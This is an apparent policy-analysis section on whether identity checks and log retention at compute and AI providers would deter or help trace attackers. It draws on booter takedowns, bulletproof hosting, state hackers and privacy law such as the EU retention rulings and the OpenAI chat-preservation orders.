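The University of Cambridge attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. Such rules could ruin a spammer who needs 10,000 accounts and makes a dollar from each, but they would hardly affect a thief who needs forty accounts to steal records worth $50,000. A verified cloud account would cost more than a text message, but probably not enough to deter the thief. Buyers can also switch to another country's numbers. When Russia banned registering accounts for other people, vendors stopped offering Russian numbers but kept selling numbers from other countries.

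### Seized websites and sanctioned hosts

A booter is a website that overloads other people's sites with traffic for a fee, often a few dollars a month. In December 2022 the FBI seized the domains of 48 booters, about half of those in operation. A second round of seizures in May 2023 targeted eleven booters, nine of which had also been targeted in the first.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured the results with four sets of attack data. The first round cut attacks by 20 to 40 per cent for six weeks at most, and some of that drop may have been the usual lull around Christmas. Twenty-five of the 48 booters came back, half of those within 19 hours. After the second round, all eleven returned and the number of attacks hardly changed. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) found that an earlier operation against 15 booter websites, in December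 2018, also reduced attack traffic only temporarily.

The seizures drove some people out of the business. Twenty-three of the first 48 booters never returned, and those that did attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors. One operator wrote that the income was too risky with so much police action. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may remove only the less committed operators, leaving others to meet the demand. A seizure closes the supplier altogether, which is harsher than an identity check, so the six-week effect is a discouraging sign for milder rules.

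Criminals who avoid mainstream clouds can use "bulletproof" hosting companies, which rent out servers and ignore victims' complaints and legal demands. The US Treasury sanctioned one of them, Aeza Group, in July 2025. The security company Silent Push found some of Aeza's IP addresses moving to a network that had been allocated only on 10 July and already had more than 2,100 addresses. Aeza had rebranded, according to The Record, and the United States and Britain later sanctioned a front company called Hypercore. According to CyberScoop's *Five Eyes just made life harder for bulletproof hosting providers*, those sanctions also covered people who had helped Aeza evade the earlier ones.

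Another host, Stark Industries, learned from the press about 12 days in advance that the EU planned to sanction its owners. It changed its name and moved many of its addresses to a new company in Moldova, according to Krebs on Security's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025). A phone number reused from the old company revealed the connection. These reports describe how the hosts adapted but don't measure whether their customers carried out fewer attacks.

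Moving criminals to bulletproof hosts could still help the hospital, because it can block such a host's entire network with little risk of turning away patients. Many services the hospital relies on probably run on Amazon, so it can't block Amazon's entire network.

### Careless companies and opportunists

A careless company is deciding how much to spend on supervising its agents, not whether to attack anyone. Suppose good supervision costs $20,000 a year and reduces the chance of a serious accident by five percentage points. An accident costs the company $500,000, but only if the victim traces it. If victims trace half of all accidents, supervision saves the company an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × $500,000 = $12,500, which is less than it costs. If they trace 90 per cent, it saves $22,500, and the company is better off paying for supervision.

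These numbers are invented too, but such a large improvement in tracing is plausible for companies that rent machines under their own names, since they have assets to lose and don't try to hide. Good records of which customer had which address might be enough to trace them. A logging duty would also remove an incentive to keep incomplete logs, since a company that keeps full logs now may be preserving evidence against itself.

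Being easy to identify isn't enough to deter a company if the penalty is weak or slow. TD Bank, a well-known and closely regulated company, agreed to pay $3 billion for letting criminal networks launder money through its accounts. According to Maryland Today, a bank might take that risk because the rules are weak, prosecutors rarely bring criminal charges, and executives can change jobs before an investigation ends.

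Opportunists have little skill and often don't understand the risk. Many booter customers wrongly believed their actions were legal. Vu and colleagues recorded visits to the seized websites and found that only about 2 per cent came through a public proxy, which would have hidden the visitor's address. People like this could now rent a few machines and run a ready-made attack agent, probably from an account in their own name. An identity check might deter some of them.

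A warning might work as well as identification and logging rules and cost less. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements telling people who searched for booters, which are denial-of-service attacks sold as a service, that such attacks were illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. A compute provider could show new customers a similar warning, though it would need to keep showing it.

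### Professional criminals

Professional attackers will probably respond to customer checks mainly by switching suppliers. Spammers, money launderers and bulletproof hosts all adapted within weeks or months when one route closed. Attackers can also get round the checks with a stolen account or a shell company. The extra cost matters mostly to those who work in bulk for small profits.

Better records can still help investigators identify professionals after the event, if someone reuses a phone number or logs in once from home. But the chance of punishment depends heavily on where they live. If the police in their country won't act, raising the chance of identification from 1 to 50 per cent may leave the chance of punishment close to zero.

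### Hackers who work for states

Identifying an operator is even less likely to lead to an arrest when the operator works for the government that would have to make it. States can also afford convincing front companies, or can run agents on hijacked cloud accounts, so identity checks are unlikely to deter them. Governments that want to punish state hackers have mostly used indictments and sanctions.

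In May 2014, American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with stealing secrets from American companies. None has stood trial. In September 2015, with the United States threatening sanctions, the two countries agreed not to hack each other's companies for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply since mid-2014.

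This is probably the best example of deterring a state, but other explanations are possible. China was reorganising its army at the time, and its hackers may have become better at avoiding detection. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. There is even less evidence of deterrence with Russia. The military intelligence unit whose officers were charged in 2020 over attacks including Olympic Destroyer attacked Ukraine's electricity grid in 2022.

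Charges may affect individuals more than governments. In July 2025, Italian police arrested a Chinese man at a Milan airport at the request of the United States, which accuses him of hacking for China's Ministry of State Security. His lawyer said they had the wrong man. A contractor who hopes to travel or work abroad has more to lose from an indictment than an army officer. Sanctions can also make it harder for a hacking group to pay for servers and domains in the West, though Aeza and Stark evaded them.

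### What attribution achieves without deterrence

A rule that deters nobody can still prevent crime if it helps police catch people who would have offended again. Suppose a rule raises the chance of punishment from 1 to 3 per cent, and 1,000 thieves each attack a hospital anyway. The police catch 30 of them instead of 10. If each of the extra 20 would otherwise have carried out ten more attacks, the rule prevents 200 attacks. The benefit would be smaller if other criminals took their place, as new booters did after the seizures.

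A provider can stop an operation that is under way by suspending the right account, whatever name is on it. This works against states and professionals as well as careless companies, unless the operator has other accounts ready.

The account can also help identify other victims. If the forty machines contacted six more hospitals, the provider's records may be the only way to find out, and those hospitals could then change any stolen passwords before anyone used them. OpenAI's call to Hugging Face began as a similar warning about stolen credentials.

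More victims could claim compensation too, but if the chance of identification rose only from 1 to 3 per cent, 97 victims in 100 would still have nobody to sue.

Investigators and developers can also learn from an operation without punishing anyone, and the logs help them do this more than the operator's name does. For example, the records from the Hugging Face attack revealed weaknesses that other companies can look for in their own test environments. If the hospital's visitor turned out to be the waiting-times agent, its operator could correct the instructions, and other operators could test whether their own agents behave the same way.

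## What do these rules cost in privacy?

Records that could identify the hospital's visitor would also cover millions of customers who have done nothing wrong. Most of them would never notice. The loss of privacy would mainly harm people with a good reason to stay anonymous, but it would also harm everyone else if the records leaked or someone used them for another purpose.

### Who pays

Journalists and dissidents often need a server, for example to publish a website or receive documents from sources. In 2004 the Chinese journalist Shi Tao used a Yahoo email account to tell a foreign website how the government wanted the press to handle the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. Yahoo gave the authorities account records that helped identify him, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. The American cloud proposal would require foreign resellers, including some that operate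 under governments that jail journalists, to keep identity files on their customers.

People hiding from a stalker or a violent partner may not want their home address in a company's files. There seems to be no published case of an abuser finding a victim through a cloud provider's records, but it has happened with other routine records. In 1989 a stalker killed the American actress Rebecca Schaeffer after a private detective got her address from California's motor vehicle department. A cloud provider's files are harder to obtain than those records were, so the main dangers are leaks and dishonest employees.

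A compute provider that keeps copies of passports risks leaking them, and leaks of identity papers are well documented. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that intruders might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents through one of its contractors. Discord had collected the documents to check users' ages.

Logging also affects people who never chose to use an agent. If a clinic's agent sorts patients' emails, the model vendor's log may contain those emails. Even people who use a chatbot directly may not know who can read their conversations. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that outside companies' staff reviewed millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). No court seems to have ruled on the case.

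To protect trade secrets and meet their duties to clients, some companies buy model access on terms that forbid the vendor to store anything. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI never logs inputs or outputs for customers with such an agreement, and normally deletes other customers' API calls from its logs after 30 days. These terms also limit tracing. If the hospital's visitor had such an agreement, OpenAI would have no old conversations to search for the code from the hospital's pages.

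### Keeping records on everyone in Europe

European courts treat keeping records about everyone as an intrusion, even if nobody looks at the records. A 2006 directive made phone and internet companies keep data on who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down the directive because it covered people with no link to crime and put no proper limits on access. Two years later, the Court ruled that member states could not impose general retention through their own laws either.

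In 2020 the court allowed exceptions to this ban. It accepted general retention for limited periods during a serious threat to national security. It also accepted general retention of the IP addresses people connect from, if the purpose is to fight serious crime. The same ruling applied the basic ban to hosting companies, so the ban probably covers compute providers too.

The most important ruling for tracing machines is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024). It concerned a French agency that matches IP addresses to names so it can send warnings to people who share pirated films and music. The Court ruled that states may require internet access providers to keep everyone's IP addresses to fight any kind of crime, as long as the data cannot be used to draw precise conclusions about anyone's private life (press release in IEU Monitoring, *Judgment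 of the Court in Case C-470/21*, 2024). To prevent such conclusions, providers must keep a "genuinely watertight separation" between different kinds of data (OPI, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-470/21*).

eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* describes this as a partial departure from the Court's strict approach. The campaign group that brought the case was blunter. La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) objects that the ruling permits mass, automated access to people's identities for petty purposes, without a court's prior approval.

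A European law requiring compute providers to record which customer had which address might well be lawful under the 2024 ruling, though the Court was considering access providers and nobody seems to have tested whether its reasoning extends to compute providers. A duty to keep everyone's flow records would be much harder to defend, because those records show whom each machine contacted, and a duty to keep every agent's conversations would be harder still. The European Commission may try to settle some of this. EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025) reported that a Commission proposal on data retention was expected in 2026.

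The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what companies store voluntarily. It sets no fixed period for logs, but a company needs a lawful purpose for keeping personal data and must delete the data when they are no longer needed for that purpose. These limits can apply to the hospital's own log, because the Court held in *Breyer* (2016) that a visitor's IP address may be personal data for a website that has legal means of identifying the visitor. Security is a legitimate purpose, so the hospital can keep its log for a reasonable time. An American retention rule would not automatically justify keeping Europeans' data, because the GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers only EU and member-state law.

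### What the American constitution protects

American constitutional law is more permissive. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, but the Supreme Court held in the 1970s that it does not protect records people hand to a bank or the numbers they dial through a phone company. In 1974 the Court upheld a law requiring banks to keep records of customers' identities and transactions. The name on a cloud account would probably have no more constitutional protection than a bank record, which leaves the Stored Communications Act as the main safeguard.

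US courts have limited the government's access to records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location history, because it reveals so much about a person's life. In 2010, a federal appeals court had already required a warrant for the contents of emails, and an agent's conversations with its model arguably deserve similar treatment. In 2015, the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to contest a request before a neutral decision-maker. The ruling did not affect the requirement that hotels keep the registers.

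The First Amendment protects anonymous publishing, so an American who had to show a passport to rent a web server might be able to challenge the requirement in court. But the Supreme Court said in 2020 that foreign citizens outside American territory have no constitutional rights. The people the cloud proposal would identify therefore have the weakest constitutional claim against it.

### The order to keep every chat

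A preservation order can affect people who have nothing to do with a case. In one copyright dispute, The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for training its models on their articles. The publishers suspected that users who got ChatGPT to reproduce articles might be especially likely to delete the conversation. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. Days later she refused to reconsider or narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

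The order covered free and most paid ChatGPT accounts, as well as API calls, but not business and university versions or customers whose data OpenAI never stored. Hundreds of millions of people could therefore delete a conversation that OpenAI still kept. The Decoder reports that some companies thought the order might breach their contracts with OpenAI.

OpenAI's general duty to preserve data ended on 26 September 2025. Under the agreement described in MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), OpenAI kept what it had already saved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain. Willison (2025) notes in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* that it also had to keep preserving data from accounts the Times had flagged. The publishers had in effect accepted targeted preservation instead of general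 preservation, but only after more than four months. OpenAI said in October that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the saved data.

A second dispute concerned logs that OpenAI already kept routinely. The publishers asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed. It then proposed to search those itself and hand over only the relevant ones, arguing that the full sample would expose millions of unrelated conversations. In January 2026 a district judge upheld an order for all 20 million. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), he considered three safeguards sufficient: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order restricting use of the data. He also held that the court did not have to choose the least burdensome method.

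In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). That brought the total to 108 million, close to the 120 million the publishers first requested.

Removing personal details may have damaged the evidence. The first sample allegedly contained so many redactions that the court called it unusable (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*). In July the publishers, filing as News Plaintiffs (2026), asked for sanctions and accused OpenAI of misrepresenting its ability to search its training data. One of their lawyers accused the company of hiding and destroying evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). The court does not seem to have ruled on these allegations. In November the publishers were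 still waiting for a decision on summary judgment (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

The dispute over searching matters for agents because the canary protocol also relies on vendors to search their own logs. That protects other customers' conversations, but a victim who distrusts the vendor has little reason to believe a "no match" result. An independent examiner could run the search on the vendor's systems instead. Removing identities is less useful in attribution than in copyright cases, because the hospital eventually needs to know whose account it was, while the publishers mostly need to know what ChatGPT wrote.

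OpenAI had chosen to keep tens of billions of conversations, even though it presented itself as its users' defender. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, argued that companies that really cared about privacy would not collect all this data to begin with.

### Objections to the cloud rule

Civil-liberties groups raised similar concerns about the American proposal to identify foreign cloud customers. The most detailed filing came from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), which supported the aim of stopping foreign attackers. It argued that Americans would still have to show identity documents despite being exempt. Foreign visitors can get American driving licences, so a provider that wanted documentary proof of a customer's exemption would need something like a passport or a green card. The provider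 would then probably keep a copy in case an auditor asked for it, which could endanger journalists and dissidents. CDT wanted the rule to require providers to destroy such documents promptly.

Not keeping copies of identity documents would improve privacy with little loss of the information the rule is meant to collect. The rule exempts Americans once a provider has established their status, so keeping copies of their passports adds nothing to that information. For foreigners, it requires only a description of the evidence a customer supplied.

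CDT also called the two-year retention period disproportionate because it would apply to every foreign customer, however low the risk. The stored data would attract the kind of attacker the rule is meant to stop, and some customers might move to less secure foreign providers. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) adds that governments would demand access to the data and warns of harm to civil society groups and marginalised people around the world. Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) also objects on free-speech grounds.

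CDT and the Global Network Initiative pointed out that the proposed reports on AI training would conflict with the Stored Communications Act, because providers would give the government customer records without legal process. CDT accepted that the duty to keep records did not conflict with the Act. The objection to the reports is strong, but their main legal basis is no longer in force.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, which had challenged the proposed rule's scope, cost and effectiveness, also raised a privacy problem. The rule covers "proxy services", which might include virtual private networks (VPNs). If so, people who use VPNs to avoid surveillance would have to identify themselves first, and some would stop using them. Exempting VPNs would protect these users, but attackers also use VPNs to hide.

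The Bureau of Industry and Security had already answered some of these points in its response to comments from 2021. Providers would have to store the records securely and show them only to people who needed them. The Bureau said police needed a two-year window to get access if an account came under suspicion. It said only that the data were either not protected by the GDPR or covered by its exemptions, which is a thin answer for a rule affecting so many Europeans. It also asked for ideas on how to delete data securely and verify customers while revealing less about them. An agency normally answers comments on a proposal when it issues the final rule, so the 2024 filings seem to have had no official reply.

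Others defended identity checks. The International Center for Law & Economics argued that providers may not bear all the harm that anonymous accounts cause, and so may offer too many of them. It suggested that the government consider a broader rule requiring providers to identify business customers, foreign or domestic. A rule limited to businesses would exempt both a dissident with a personal website and a thief who signed up as a private individual.

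### How many records for each criminal?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule makes providers identify four million customers, of whom 400 are malicious. If half of the 400 use false identities, the records can lead investigators to the other 200. Providers would then collect 20,000 identity records for each malicious customer traced (4,000,000 ÷ 200).

If providers instead identified only customers whose use looks risky, such as new accounts that start more than twenty machines in an hour, the rule would cover 80,000 customers, including 240 of the malicious ones. Half of those 240 would again use false identities.

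| | Identify everyone | Identify risky users only |
|---|---|---|
| Customers identified | 4,000,000 | 80,000 |
| Malicious customers among them | 400 | 240 |
| Malicious customers traced | 200 | 120 |
| Records for each one traced | 20,000 | about 670 |
| Average number of records leaked a year | 40,000 | 800 |

The last row assumes a 1 per cent chance each year that all the records leak. A stored record does no harm until someone misuses it, so leaks may be a better measure of the loss of privacy than the number of records.

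The narrower rule needs about one-thirtieth as many records for each person traced, but it traces 80 fewer people. Tracing those 80 would mean identifying the remaining 3.92 million customers, or 49,000 records for each additional person traced. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the 80 people do. One person who spends months stealing patient records from a single machine could do more damage than a hundred who overload websites.

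The narrower rule would miss operators who work slowly, divide the machines among many accounts or hijack an established account. Many of them would have given a false name anyway, so the loss may be smaller than 80. The example also treats every record as new. If providers already hold accurate details for three million of the customers, a general rule would intrude on fewer people than the table shows, but it would add fewer successful traces.

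### Less intrusive designs

Tiered checks apply the same idea to the whole life of an account. A provider could accept an email address and a payment for one small machine, but require verified identity before a customer starts forty at once. Most personal websites would stay in the lowest tier. Honest companies that suddenly need many machines would have to verify their identity, but they usually have less reason to stay anonymous. The IST, a security think tank, has studied how providers could instead qualify for the American proposal's exemption for abuse-deterrence programmes, possibly through a consortium.

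Targeted preservation stores more data only after something has gone wrong. Once the hospital reports forty addresses, the provider preserves the records for the accounts behind them and continues deleting everyone else's. This is far less intrusive than the order OpenAI faced in May 2025, but it works only if the records still exist when the request arrives.

Providers therefore need to keep some logs routinely, though they can keep them for a short time if investigators are quick. Thirty days of logs would have been enough for the Swedish hospital if each company had named the next within a day. A provider following India's 180-day rule would hold six times as many logs at any moment. But with a thirty-day limit, a hospital that noticed the theft after two months would find the logs already deleted.

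A compromise would be to keep different records for different periods. Providers could keep the list of which account had which address for perhaps a year, because it is small, reveals little by itself and is what investigators need first. They could delete flow records and agents' conversations much sooner. The 2024 ruling lends some support to this approach, as long as providers store the address list separately.

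The same choice arises with agent identifiers. He et al. point out that a record can cover a whole session, each call or each message. More detailed records make it easier to show which agent did what, but they also let a service link more of one agent's activity over time.

Requiring independent approval would keep the records but restrict who can connect them to a person. A judge or another independent body would have to agree before a provider revealed a name, which an American subpoena does not normally require. The 2024 European ruling requires such approval only when the connection could reveal much about someone's private life. Some American courts already apply a similar condition in lawsuits over anonymous speech. In 2001 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that a company had to try to notify an anonymous online critic and produce evidence for its claim before it could learn the critic's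 name.

Police could have records preserved at once and seek approval afterwards, so that records kept for only 30 days don't expire during the wait. They could also trace most of the chain without approval, because learning that an address belongs to a German reseller does not expose anyone's private life. Only the last step, from an account to a person, would need approval. Splitting the records between two bodies, as China's agent-identity system does, adds a second obstacle to misuse.

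These protections depend on someone being willing to refuse an improper request. A Chinese judge would probably have approved a request for Shi Tao's name, and two Chinese agencies would probably have complied. People in his position are safest with a provider that never learned who they were.
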